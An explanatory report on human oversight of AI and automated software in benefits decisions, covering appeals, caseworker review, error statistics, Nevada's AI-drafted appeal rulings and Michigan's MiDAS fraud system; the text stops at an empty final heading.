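# Human review of AI-assisted benefits decisions: appeals, co-pilot tools, and automation with escalation

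## How agencies decide benefits cases, and what human control over AI means

Public benefits are payments and services, such as food aid, unemployment pay, disability support and health cover, that governments provide to people who meet conditions set in law. When someone applies, the agency makes a determination, which is its formal decision on whether they are eligible or how much they receive. Caseworkers, the staff who handle claims, used to make determinations from interviews and paper files. Agencies now use software for parts of this work, and in some programmes the software makes the determination by itself.

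Human review means a person checks the software's output and can change it. It matters most for adverse decisions, which deny, cut, end or reclaim a benefit, or accuse the claimant of fraud. If the claimant was entitled to the benefit, the adverse decision is a wrongful denial, and the claimant has to find other money for rent and food until somebody corrects it.

By 2026 AI was common in benefits work, though the counts are crude. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,611 uses of AI of every kind across US federal agencies in 2025. It also cites an assessment by Code for America, a non-profit that works on government technology, which found AI in state document processing, fraud detection and eligibility work. Maryland, which handles more than 150,000 documents a month by hand, has contracted with the AI developer Anthropic for an assistant to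 help residents apply and caseworkers verify documents. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, a policy analyst links the growth partly to stricter work requirements and more frequent renewals, which arrive in 2027 for Medicaid (public health cover for people on low incomes) and SNAP (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, formerly food stamps).

### One claim, from application to appeal

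Suppose a warehouse lays off a packer and she applies in March 2026 for unemployment insurance, which each US state runs under federal oversight. She names her employers and gives her reason for leaving. The agency then looks up the wages that employers have reported and asks the warehouse why the job ended. Software can turn her uploaded pay slips into text and match her details against the wage records. Those records may already be incomplete. If the warehouse treated her as an independent contractor, her wages will be missing, as O'Rourke explains in *Workers Denied* (2025), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group.

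*The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the determination to two main questions: whether the claimant earned enough to qualify, and whether she lost the job through no fault of her own. The first is mostly arithmetic. States typically count wages in a base period, the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. For a claim in March 2026, that period runs from October 2024 to September 2025. If the packer started work in August 2025, only two months of her wages count, and she may fall short. Many states then have to try an alternative base period, usually the last four completed quarters, which would include five months of her wages. By the federal review for 2023, 39 states had adopted one. Software can apply the earnings test without a caseworker if the wage records are right.

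The second question can require judgement. If the warehouse reports that she walked out, and she says it sent her home, somebody has to weigh the two accounts. AI may summarise the file for a caseworker, draft further questions to both sides, or score the claim for fraud risk and set it aside. An agency could also let the software decide.

The agency then sends a notice, a letter with the result and the reasons, which software can also draft. If the packer is approved, she must keep showing that she is able to work, available and looking. Federal auditors label a denial "monetary" when the claimant earned too little in wages, "separation" when it is based on how the job ended, and "nonseparation" when the claimant did not meet the continuing conditions.

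A SNAP claim follows much the same process, with an interview and proof of income in place of the employer's report. Federal law gives the state 30 days to get benefits to an eligible household, or seven in urgent cases, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the programme. States typically approve a household for six or 12 months, then ask for new evidence and make another determination. Axios notes that people can lose a benefit they still qualify for because of a small mismatch between the incomes they report on two aid applications.

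A claimant who disagrees with a decision can appeal. According to Moody on the Market's *Michigan unemployment system shows mixed results in 2025 report*, Michigan's unemployment agency resolved most first-level disputes in about 24 days in 2025, faster than the federal standard requires.

### Rules engines, risk models and language models

Agencies use three kinds of software along this path, and each goes wrong in a different way. A rules engine applies instructions that people have written based on the law, such as the base-period sum above. It gives the same answer to the same facts every time, so when a programmer misreads a legal rule, the engine repeats the mistake in every case where that rule applies.

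A statistical risk model uses past cases to estimate the probability of an event, such as fraud in a claim, and staff or software act on the score. Somebody has to choose what the model predicts and the score at which the agency acts. Yoo and colleagues point out that on a technology team these choices usually fall to data scientists, far removed from the caseworker who later opens the file.

A language model produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. This lets it handle letters, medical notes and free-text answers that a rules engine cannot read, but it also means the model can write a fluent summary that includes something not in the file. A caseworker who reads only the summary cannot notice this.

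Only the last two are AI in the usual modern sense, but the question of human control arises with all of them. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) deliberately treat simple and sophisticated algorithms together in *Rethinking the Loop*, a joint report by the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub.

### The spectrum of AI integration

A tool's effect on a claim depends more on the job the agency gives it than on the type of tool. Martin and colleagues, including the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, list nine such jobs in an unemployment agency, ranked by their probable influence on the outcome.

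| Use of AI, from smaller to larger influence | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Basic process automation | Collects several documents into one file |
| Improved text recognition | Turns scanned documents into text and routes them |
| Document interpretation and translation | Summarises and translates documents, and brings up relevant facts |
| Checking for potential errors | Looks for mistakes in draft decisions |
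| Clustering cases for scheduling | Groups cases to set the order in which staff decide them |
| Customer service chatbot | Deals with claimants' common questions |
| Flagging claims to investigate | Marks claims as suspected fraud without further investigation |
| Preliminary decision | Proposes a result for a person to review |
| Automatic adjudication | Decides some issues, or the whole claim, with no human review |

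The list is meant to support the argument that putting every use of AI in benefits under one set of safeguards burdens harmless tools as well as dangerous ones. For example, suppose claimants may opt out of "AI review", and the term covers software that checks whether a form is blank. If many people opt out, the agency has to run two processes side by side, and everybody waits longer. On this view, scrutiny should instead increase with the tool's autonomy.

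It is hard to know how autonomous a tool is. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, advises organisations to presume automation wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. On that view, a "preliminary decision" that caseworkers nearly always accept belongs in the bottom row of the table, whatever the procedure manual calls it. Martin and colleagues partly accept this, since they want agencies to evaluate the software and its human users together and to check a random sample of AI outputs regularly. But agencies have to put safeguards in place before they have those results, and the two approaches differ at that stage.

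The order of the rows is also open to question. A fraud flag that stops payment while nobody investigates is effectively an adverse decision for the claimant, and a chatbot that gives somebody the wrong deadline can end a claim before the agency makes a determination. The ranking is a sensible first guess about risk, but an agency would still need to trace what happens to a claim after each output.

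### When a person enters, and who brings them in

The table sorts tools by what the software does. Human review also varies by when it happens and by who or what triggers it.

In appeals-based review, the system decides the case, and a person reviews it only if the claimant contests the decision. A claimant who does not understand the notice, or who gives up, therefore gets no human review.

In co-pilot review, AI recommends, drafts, summarises or flags, and a caseworker makes every determination. The agency builds this review into every case, so claimants do not have to pursue an appeal to get it. Its weak point is the caseworker's attention, because people tend to follow a system's output even when there are signs that it is wrong (automation bias).

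Under automation with escalation, the system decides the cases it is allowed to decide and refers the rest to staff, using criteria set by the agency. The EDPS warns that a system can register high uncertainty and continue anyway unless its designers have built in a mechanism for handing over the case. Its example of a proper trigger is a welfare claim in which income records conflict with the income the applicant declared.

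Agencies combine the three forms of review. In the packer's case, a rules engine might settle the wage question alone, while a caseworker might use an AI summary to decide why the job ended. The file might also go to an investigator because of its fraud score, and the packer could appeal against any adverse result. It therefore makes more sense to ask which form of review covers a particular decision than which one an agency uses.

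Some arrangements that people describe as human involvement fall outside all three. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban mention designs in which a person supplies information to the AI and the AI makes the final determination. A caseworker in such a design is only doing data entry. They also think that focusing on single decisions is too narrow. They want recipients and other affected people to have a say much earlier, including on whether an agency should adopt the system at all, since someone reviewing decisions at the end can seldom repair a bad choice made at the start.

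### What makes human control meaningful

Human control is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, information, time and competence to change the outcome, and does change it when it is wrong. A person's presence in the process is little evidence of such control. The EDPS uses a similar list by Sterz and colleagues (2024). That list requires the system to give the operator a way to intervene, and the operator to have relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risk to the people affected.

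For a caseworker, authority means being able to reverse the software's result without a manager's permission and without harm to their own position. Information means the evidence itself (the pay slips, the employer's statement, the rule applied) as well as a score or recommendation. Time means long enough to read that evidence, and it tends to shrink when an agency has bought the software to speed up its work. Competence means knowing both the benefit rules and the ways the system is likely to fail. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban admit that nobody yet knows exactly what training for this should look like, and they advise agencies to monitor whatever approach they choose.

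The last part of the definition, that the reviewer does change wrong results, is the easiest to leave out because it has to be measured. The override rate, the share of AI recommendations that reviewers change, is not enough to show this, because a rate near zero could come from an excellent system or from reviewers who approve everything. Distinguishing the two requires a separate check of which cases were wrong.

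It is harder still to ensure that reviewers have good intentions. The EDPS describes experiments by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some used a decision-support system designed to reduce bias, and others used one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to favour their company's interests. The finding may not apply exactly to benefits staff, who work for public bodies, but they too have managers and targets.

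Poland's public employment service shows how a system can meet the formal requirement for human oversight and fail the others. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories by age, education, work history and similar data, and the category determined how much support each person could get. Client advisors supervised the algorithm and had the authority to override its classifications. In practice, the EDPS reports, some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above, which took away that authority. The way the system presented its results also made it hard for advisors to judge whether a classification fitted the individual. Heavy workloads left them little time, and they lacked sufficient training and clear guidance on when to step in. The EDPS concludes that they could not intervene meaningfully.

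### How well casework does without much AI

None of this shows that agencies would do better to leave the work to people alone, since ordinary casework is slow and often wrong. The official figures mostly reflect work in which staff gather the facts and make the judgements, although states already use rules software and programmers cause some of the errors.

The best-known measure is SNAP's payment error rate, the dollars overpaid or underpaid as a share of all SNAP benefits issued, estimated from audited samples. USDA (2026) put it at 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, or $10.1 billion. Overpayments made up 9.28 points and underpayments 1.33, according to *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026), an analysis from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the recent SNAP cuts. The rate does not measure fraud. Most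 errors are honest mistakes by households, staff or programmers, and state agencies were at fault for more than half of the overpaid dollars in 2023. The rules are also hard to learn, and a new eligibility worker often needs a year or more to become fully proficient.

Unemployment insurance does worse on payments. Miller's Federal News Network article *Improper payments rose to $183B in 2025* (2026) gives an improper payment rate of 14.9%, about $5.6 billion, for fiscal 2025. The estimate is based on audits of roughly 24,000 cases a year, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity*. One cause is that agencies often cannot verify eligibility before they have to pay, according to *How states can improve UI eligibility verification* (2025), an event page from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank whose researchers want employers to file a standard form when a job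 ends. Reviewing the same incomplete files faster or with better judgement would not fix that.

States differ widely in how quickly they decide benefits cases. USDA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Application Processing Timeliness* shows that Wisconsin processed 97% of SNAP applications on time and Georgia 61%, although applicants caused some of the delays, for example by missing an interview. Martin and colleagues report that unemployment agencies paid 97% of claims on time before the pandemic but fewer than 60% when applications surged. Agencies that pay quickly can still make many errors. Michigan issued 89% of first unemployment payments within 21 days in 2025, but by the agency's own figures it made about 21% of its payments incorrectly.

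The SNAP payment error rate does not count wrongful denials. From October 2027, most states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5% to 15% of benefit costs themselves, but there is no comparable penalty for refusing eligible people. A state that buys AI to check SNAP cases for payment errors is therefore trying to lower a rate that leaves out wrongful denials.

USDA tracks denials through a separate case and procedural error rate, which covers households whose SNAP benefits a state has denied, ended or suspended. The rate includes any error in the action, even a late letter or a missing sentence in a notice. USDA's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) gives a national figure of 43.81%, with South Dakota at 7% and Georgia at 82%. These are shares of denials, terminations and suspensions, many of which were correct, so FRAC (2026), the Food Research & Action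 Center, an anti-hunger group, is mistaken to take a rate above 50% to mean that a state has wrongfully denied or cut off more than half of its eligible applicants and participants. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* shows that in 2023, when the overall rate was 44.5%, the decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases. That 17% is the closest figure to a wrongful denial rate for SNAP. It is already high and may be too low because, as FRAC notes, an applicant who cannot get through to a caseworker for the required interview counts as properly denied.

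In unemployment insurance too, a denial can contain an error and still reach the right result. O'Rourke finds that between 9% and 19% of denials over ten years were improper, meaning that the worker was entitled to the money. In 2023, California's monetary denials had an error rate of 97%, but about 26% were improper. In nearly three quarters of the errors, the state failed to follow the alternative base period procedure, but the worker would not have qualified anyway. Nationally, 11% of monetary denials were improper. The state figures are rough because they come from small samples, with 134 cases for California.

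A procedural error can do harm even when the decision is right. In the 2023 SNAP figures, 18% of notices were inaccurate and 15% were not specific, clear or understandable. In 7% of cases the state sent no notice, so those households had no letter explaining why they were without food aid or how to contest the decision.

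## Appeals-based review: how a person comes to see a decision after it is made

Appeals-based review depends on the notice that those households never received. A wrongly denied claimant is paid only if several steps all succeed. She has to receive the notice and understand it, object before the deadline, and reach somebody who will record the objection. She has to get by while she waits, with or without the benefit. An official at the agency, and then perhaps an independent judge, has to find the mistake, and the agency has to pay what the ruling orders. If software caused the mistake, somebody should also fix the software, though appeals rarely lead to that.

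The fullest records of these steps come from disability benefits in the UK and the US, where staff rather than AI generally make the first decision. These records are still useful because a refusal starts the same steps whether a caseworker or a program made it.

### The decision and the notice

A claimant can usually contest only a formal decision. If a fraud score freezes the packer's claim and nobody makes a determination, she has nothing to appeal and can only wait or complain. Once the agency decides, the notice has to reach her and give the actual reason. If she learns that the agency thinks she walked out, she can send the message in which her supervisor told her to go home. If the letter contains little more than the word "ineligible", she has to guess which evidence would help.

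In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) developed an automated way to check notices and tested it on CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. They used a language model to turn the state's eligibility rules into formal logical statements, then extracted the agency's explanation and the facts of each case from 50 appeal decisions in a public register. The disputes covered income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, compared each explanation with the rules. When they conflict, the solver finds a small group of statements that cannot all be true, which identifies the rule that the explanation breaks.

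Suppose a county refuses a household for having too much income, but the income figure in its notice is below the limit. The rule, the figure and the refusal cannot all be right, so the notice fails the check. The household might still be ineligible for a reason the county left out of the notice, such as residency. A failed notice therefore does not prove that the denial was wrong, as Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla point out. They report that the check exposed legal faults in explanations that looked complete to human readers. All 50 cases come from disputes that reached the hearings division, so the results do not show how common such faults are in other claimants' notices.

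Some agencies are trying to write clearer notices. According to WOWO's *Indiana workforce agency uses AI to simplify government documents*, Indiana uses a tool built on Google's Gemini language model to redraft unemployment documents in plain language, and staff check every draft before publication. The agency has released 58 revised documents and thinks they could reduce phone calls, filing mistakes and appeals that stem from confusion. But a clear notice should also lead some wrongly refused people to appeal who otherwise would not have. The total number of appeals could therefore rise or fall, so it is a poor measure of whether the rewriting has worked.

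### The deadline, the request and the phone queue

Claimants have to act quickly, often while they are ill or short of money. The UK's Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps with the extra costs of long-term illness or disability. Someone who disputes a PIP decision has one month to ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for a "mandatory reconsideration", although the department may accept a late request if there is a good reason. They can phone, or print a form and post it.

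For DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026), researchers interviewed 37 claimants, 20 of whom had not challenged their decision. Some of the 20 were content with the result. Others were exhausted after the application or assumed that the department would not change its decision, and some could not remember the letter explaining how to dispute it. One said, "If you challenge something, it's a fight," and had expected a challenge to be harder than applying.

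Those who did challenge faced practical obstacles. One spent about an hour and 45 minutes on hold, and others struggled to print and post their evidence. Among people DWP had refused, those confident that they qualified were more likely to object, while those who had expected a refusal generally did not challenge it. There were too few interviews to show how common each reason is, or how many of the 20 were entitled to more than they got.

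When a claimant misses a deadline, an error in the decision can go unnoticed. The US Social Security Administration runs SSI, a benefit for disabled, blind and older people with little money. Its *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program* (2026) counts claims as denied when the agency dismissed an appeal because it was late or because the claimant missed the hearing. Some of those claimants may have been eligible, but the agency never ruled on their appeals.

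Phone queues can be just as effective a barrier. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, model the queue at Missouri's social services department with data from a federal court case, *Holmes v. Knodell*. Callers were waiting for the interview that SNAP requires before approval, but a claimant who has to appeal by phone can get stuck in the same way. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, and some plaintiffs tried 10 or 20 times without getting through. Nearly half of all denials were procedural, meaning that the applicant had not completed a step such as the interview. The judge ruled that the state had violated procedural due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure.

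Part of the trouble was that SNAP applicants who hung up had nowhere else to go, so they called again and lengthened the queues. If 32% of callers give up on each attempt and all of them try again, 100 applicants generate about 147 calls. Daw and colleagues show that the standard formula for staffing a call centre recommends too few staff in this situation because it assumes that people who hang up won't call back. In their model, shorter calls and longer gaps between renewals can reduce the need for extra hiring.

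An appeal is a weak remedy when benefits are denied because no interview took place. The file is correct on that point, so an official who checks only whether the applicant completed the required steps will uphold the denial.

### Goldberg v. Kelly and payment during the wait

Whether a claimant has any money during an appeal depends partly on *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 US Supreme Court ruling that due process requires a hearing before officials end a person's welfare payments. The case was brought by New York City residents whose payments officials had ended or were about to end. The city let recipients object in writing beforehand but offered a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. The Court required timely notice with reasons, a chance to give evidence in person and question hostile witnesses, the right to bring a lawyer, and an impartial decision-maker who explains the result.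 Its main reason was that an eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on, which makes it hard to fight the decision.

A hearing before termination makes the agency bear more of the cost of delay. PIP shows how large that cost can be, although the American ruling does not apply there. The standard weekly rate for help with daily living is £76.70 in 2026–27. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), benefit appeals that closed between April and June 2026 had taken 37 weeks on average, which comes to about £2,800 at that rate. Someone who goes without the money and then wins should get it eventually, but may have borrowed or fallen behind on rent in the meantime. If payments continue instead, the agency risks not recovering money from people who lose, which gives it a reason to hear cases quickly.

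The protection only helps people who already receive a benefit, because a new applicant such as the packer has no payments to continue. It also doesn't help a recipient who never objects. Under federal SNAP rules, a household that asks for a hearing in time can generally keep its benefits at the old level until the hearing is decided, but it has to repay them if it loses, which may deter some people with good cases. The ruling also doesn't cover every programme. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court declined to require a hearing before disability insurance payments are stopped.

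### Reconsideration, hearing and correction

Many programmes put an internal review before the hearing. It can catch an error if the reviewer looks at the evidence afresh and can ask for more, and being able to ask for more seems to matter a good deal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) reports that staff began contacting claimants for further evidence in 2019. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% that January to 39% in December, and was 26% in the quarter to April 2026. Agencies do not have to include this step. From 1999, SSA let disability claimants in 10 US states skip reconsideration and go straight to a judge, before restoring the step there in 2019 and 2020.

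At the hearing, the judge or tribunal needs independence from the agency, the full file and enough time to listen. Both sides may have the right to a hearing. In unemployment insurance, an employer can appeal as well as a claimant (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*), so the warehouse could contest a decision in the packer's favour.

Long waits make even a good hearing less useful. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that injured US veterans in 2017 waited five to seven years on average for the result of a disability appeal, and that about 7% died first. Recent waits for Social Security disability benefits are much shorter but still long. SSA's *Workload and Outcome Measures FY 2025 Actuals* gives averages of 226 days for an initial decision and 241 for reconsideration. In the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for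 disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026), the agency puts the hearing stage at 265 days, its lowest level in two decades. Going through all three stages at those speeds would take about two years. In the UK, 129,000 benefit appeals were open at the end of June 2026, 63% more than a year earlier, though according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* the count may be about 5,000 too high.

After a claimant wins, the agency has to carry out the ruling and pay any arrears. If a rules engine has misread the alternative base period, the packer's win corrects her claim, but the engine can still make the same mistake on other claims. To prevent that, someone with authority over the software has to notice that several rulings concern the same rule.

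A lawsuit about the system itself can achieve more than an individual appeal. In *Barry v. Lyon*, a case that Daw and colleagues discuss, an automated data match had imposed an eligibility condition on SNAP claimants that is not in federal law. The state could fix this simply by removing the match. Individual hearings cannot keep pace with a faulty program that affects many people, such as the Michigan fraud system that falsely accused more than 20,000 unemployment claimants.

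### How many wrongful denials appeals catch

The chain can be put into a short formula. Let W be the number of wrongful denials, *a* the appeal rate among the people wrongly denied, and *r* the reversal rate for those who appeal. Appeals correct W × *a* × *r* cases, so the number left standing is:

W × (1 − *a* × *r*)

Suppose an agency wrongly denies 500 claims, 10% of those claimants appeal, and 80% of their appeals succeed. Fifty people appeal, 40 win, and 460 wrongful denials remain. If judges decided every appeal correctly, 450 would remain. Doubling the appeal rate with the same judges would leave 420, so in a system like this one, getting more people to appeal corrects more wrongful denials than improving the hearings.

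An internal review adds another point at which people drop out. Suppose 100 of the 500 wrongly denied people ask for reconsideration and the agency corrects 25 of those cases. If a third of the remaining 75 appeal to a tribunal, and it corrects 20 of their 25 cases, the two stages together correct 45 wrongful denials. The tribunal's reversal rate is 80%, but 455 of the 500 people are still wrongly denied benefits.

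The PIP figures also fall steeply from stage to stage. DWP tracks decisions made after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025, and separates first decisions from later reviews of existing awards.

| Stage | First decisions | Award reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions after an assessment | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Decisions on which claimants sought reconsideration | 20% | 12% |
| Completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
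| Completed reconsiderations followed by an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals in which DWP changed its decision before the hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Decisions overturned, of those decided at a hearing | 65% | 80% |
| Decisions overturned at a hearing, of all decisions | 3% | 1% |

Claimants won 65% of hearings on first decisions, but those wins amount to 3% of all first decisions. Adding changes at reconsideration and cases DWP conceded before a hearing brings the total to roughly 7%. These shares may still rise for recent decisions as more appeals finish. Some changes followed new evidence from the claimant, so they do not show that the original decision was wrong. Even so, DWP conceded 45% of appeals over award reviews after already reconsidering the same cases, which suggests that its internal review misses many mistakes.

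The 65% covers only people who took their case as far as a hearing. They are not a random sample, so the figure does not show that DWP gets most decisions wrong. Suppose two agencies each refuse 1,000 people, receive 50 appeals and lose 40 of them. At the first, 50 refusals were wrong and all 50 of those people appealed. At the second, 500 were wrong and only 50 of those people appealed. Both have a reversal rate of 80%, but 10 wrongful refusals remain at the first and 460 at the second.

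The error rate among people who don't appeal could be higher or lower than 65%, depending on who appeals. The interviews with PIP claimants suggest that people with stronger cases are more likely to object, which would make the rate among everyone else lower. They also suggest that exhaustion and unclear letters keep some people from objecting, which doesn't mean their claims are weaker. To find the error rate in refusals, an agency has to check a random sample that includes people who never objected, as USDA does for SNAP.

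For the same reason, reversal rates are a poor way to compare programmes. Between April and June 2026, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*, claimants won 67% of PIP hearings and 45% of hearings over Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The gap could come from worse decisions on PIP, or from differences in which claimants reach a hearing.

Nearly a third of successful applicants for US disability insurance who claimed from 2014 to 2023 won their award only after a refusal. SSA's *Annual Statistical Report on the Social Security Disability Insurance Program, 2024* finds that 29% of applicants from those years eventually won an award. The initial stage approved between 18% and 21% of applicants, depending on the year, while reconsideration added about 2% and hearings about 7%. A few may have become eligible during the long wait as their health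 got worse, but the figures also leave out people who would have won at a hearing and gave up after the first refusal.

### The case for relying on appeals

Appeals have strengths that are hard to match in other forms of review. The PIP tribunal is independent of DWP, whereas a caseworker who reviews an AI recommendation works for the agency that bought the tool and set the targets. At a hearing, claimants can explain what the file leaves out, such as being able to walk 50 metres on a good day but not on most days. Written reasons give the losing side something specific to challenge.

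Defenders of appeals-based review also argue that it saves staff time. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions. A 20-minute human check of each one would take about 3,300 hours. If 7% of claimants appeal and each appeal takes three hours, the total is 2,100 hours, all spent on disputed decisions. These numbers are invented, but they show how an agency can review cases much more thoroughly when only a few people ask for it.

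The saving from reviewing only appealed decisions depends partly on wrongly refused people not appealing. If phone queues get shorter and letters get clearer, more of them will appeal and costs will rise. An agency that relies on appeals to keep review costs low therefore has little financial reason to make appealing easy.

Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, made a broader objection in his work on disability insurance. As Daw and colleagues summarise it, burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors, so fairness has to come from managing and monitoring the whole system. This is persuasive as an account of accuracy, but it doesn't replace an individual's right to be heard, because an agency with excellent average results can still be wrong about her. An agency can offer hearings and monitor its decisions, and the formula gives it a strong reason to do both.

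### AI that drafts appeal rulings

Agencies have also begun to use AI in the appeal process, partly for clerical work. In The Century Foundation's *Can AI Improve America's Unemployment Safety Net?*, an account of a 2025 panel, a New Hampshire official describes plans to automate compiling appeal records. Nevada has gone further, with a Google-run tool that drafts the ruling.

Nevada's employment agency proposed using an AI tool for unemployment appeals in 2024, when it had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic. The backlog has since subsided. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a state employee called a referee still holds the hearing and takes evidence from both sides. The tool then uses the hearing material and relevant Nevada law to produce a ruling, which the referee has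 to approve. Claimants do not have to consent to the tool's use. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law and missed information in some documents. The agency's director says it has fixed these problems.

In March 2026 the agency planned to start using the tool within weeks. A later opinion column in The Nevada Independent, *Wrong answers, faster*, describes the tool as already in use, though its writer, the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll, is a critic of the project.

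The promised gain in speed depends on the case. Officials say the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes, and the human check adds 10 to 30 more. An easy appeal that used to take a referee 10 minutes could therefore take longer, while one that used to take three hours could take 15 to 35 minutes. Most of the saving comes from complicated cases, where the referee would otherwise spend hours working through the evidence.

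The contract requires a 90% success rate, measured by how often state workers judge the tool's decision correct, and the agency wants the true rate to be somewhat higher. At 90%, 100 of every 1,000 draft rulings would be wrong. If referees caught 70 of those, 30 wrong rulings would go out with a human signature, and a claimant would have to appeal again or go to court to challenge one.

Referees hear the witnesses themselves, which gives them one advantage over a caseworker who sees only a summary. But Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told The Nevada Independent that reviewers could trust the tool's decision too much. Driscoll adds that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will look like a bottleneck in a process designed for speed.

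Nevada's tool also turns an appeal into co-pilot review, with the same risk of automation bias, because the referee starts from a finished draft. The hearing was valuable as a check because a person who had not made the first decision worked out the answer from the evidence. If an agency used similar models for the first decision and the appeal, both could apply a rule wrongly in the same way, and the claimant would lose the appeal because of the same error.

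## Automatic decisions checked only on complaint: Michigan, Australia and Arkansas

In the 2010s Michigan, Australia and Arkansas each let software cut or reclaim benefits and left it to claimants to object. Lawsuits and official inquiries later exposed how the systems worked. Michigan's records are the most useful, because the state reviewed tens of thousands of decisions that nobody had contested.

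### Michigan: from a wage mismatch to a fraud finding

Michigan's unemployment agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. According to *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018), it replaced a 30-year-old mainframe, and the agency expected it to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of the staff. The agency also wanted to find more fraud. A contractor recommended automation partly to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they thought such a determination was too harsh.

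That remark comes from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, which describes the process in detail. Under state law, a fraud finding required that the claimant had caused an overpayment by intentionally misstating or leaving out something important. MiDAS looked for overpayments by comparing the weeks in which someone drew benefits with the wages employers reported for the quarter. The agency asked employers to break those wages down by week. If an employer did not, the software spread the quarter's wages evenly over all 13 weeks, so a person who had worked for six weeks and then lost the job appeared to have been earning while on benefits.

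Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from April 5 to June 28, 2014. She argued that the identical figures came from this averaging. The agency calculated that it had overpaid her by $362 a week, or $4,706 in all, and added a penalty of $18,824, four times the total.

The software then used a questionnaire to decide whether the claimant had acted on purpose. She was asked whether she had intentionally given false information, and why she believed she was entitled to benefits, with a list of answers to choose from. If she chose "I needed the money", or said that somebody else had filed or reported for her, the software recorded fraud even if she had denied any intention to mislead. It also recorded fraud if she did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. The US Department of Labor found that most of the intentional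 fraud cases it reviewed had been decided this way, because the claimant had not replied in time.

Many people did not know they had questions to answer. MiDAS searched up to six years back, so it often sent questions to people who had stopped claiming long before. Those who had chosen paperless contact got a generic email telling them to check their account, which did not mention fraud. Others got a letter at their last known address, and the software kept using an address even after the post office had returned mail from it. Michelle Davison's questionnaire went to a house she thought she had already left. She later gave the agency the address of the homeless shelter where she was staying, but the agency did not resend the questionnaire. She said she learned of the fraud finding when the agency took her 2015 tax refund, although she admitted that she had not checked her mail consistently.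 She won a late appeal in 2017.

Claimants received two confusing notices with the same title and form number, neither of which referred to the other. The notice alleging fraud did not explain why the agency thought the claimant had acted deliberately. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages, while interest added 1% a month to the debt.

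### Who appealed, and who paid attention

Very few people appealed within those 30 days. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) lists 4,955 fraud cases from the period that were resolved on appeal and 62,784 that were never appealed, so claimants contested roughly 7%. The state later reversed about 44,000 of the uncontested findings, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Even if all 4,955 appeals had succeeded, they would have accounted for only about one in ten of all reversed findings. In the appeals formula, *a* × *r* is therefore at most about 0.1.

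The appeals that people did file were a clear sign of a problem. Lawyers for the unemployed noticed a sharp rise in cases and, according to Charette, traced many of them to decisions made without human involvement. The backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked above 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). State auditors found that judges had upheld only 8% of the computer's fraud findings that reached them, reversed or dismissed 64%, and sent 22% back to the agency, as The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program* reports.

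Gilman (2026) argues in *Code and Consequences*, a law review article on fraud-detection software, that the appeal results were enough to alert Michigan by 2014. She cites a newspaper investigation which found that agency managers instead complained about judges who criticised MiDAS, and that a senior official in the hearings system then put pressure on those judges. The agency also had money at stake, because penalties and interest went into a fund that pays for some of its running costs. Michigan Public's *State review* puts that fund at a little over $3 million in 2011 and about $155 million in 2016.

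In April 2015 claimants sued state officials in federal court. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions that August, 22 months after launch, and in November the Department of Labor reported that Michigan had broken federal law in several ways. Appeals had helped lawyers spot the pattern, but stopping the software took a lawsuit and federal pressure.

### Why the error rate fell from 93% to 85%

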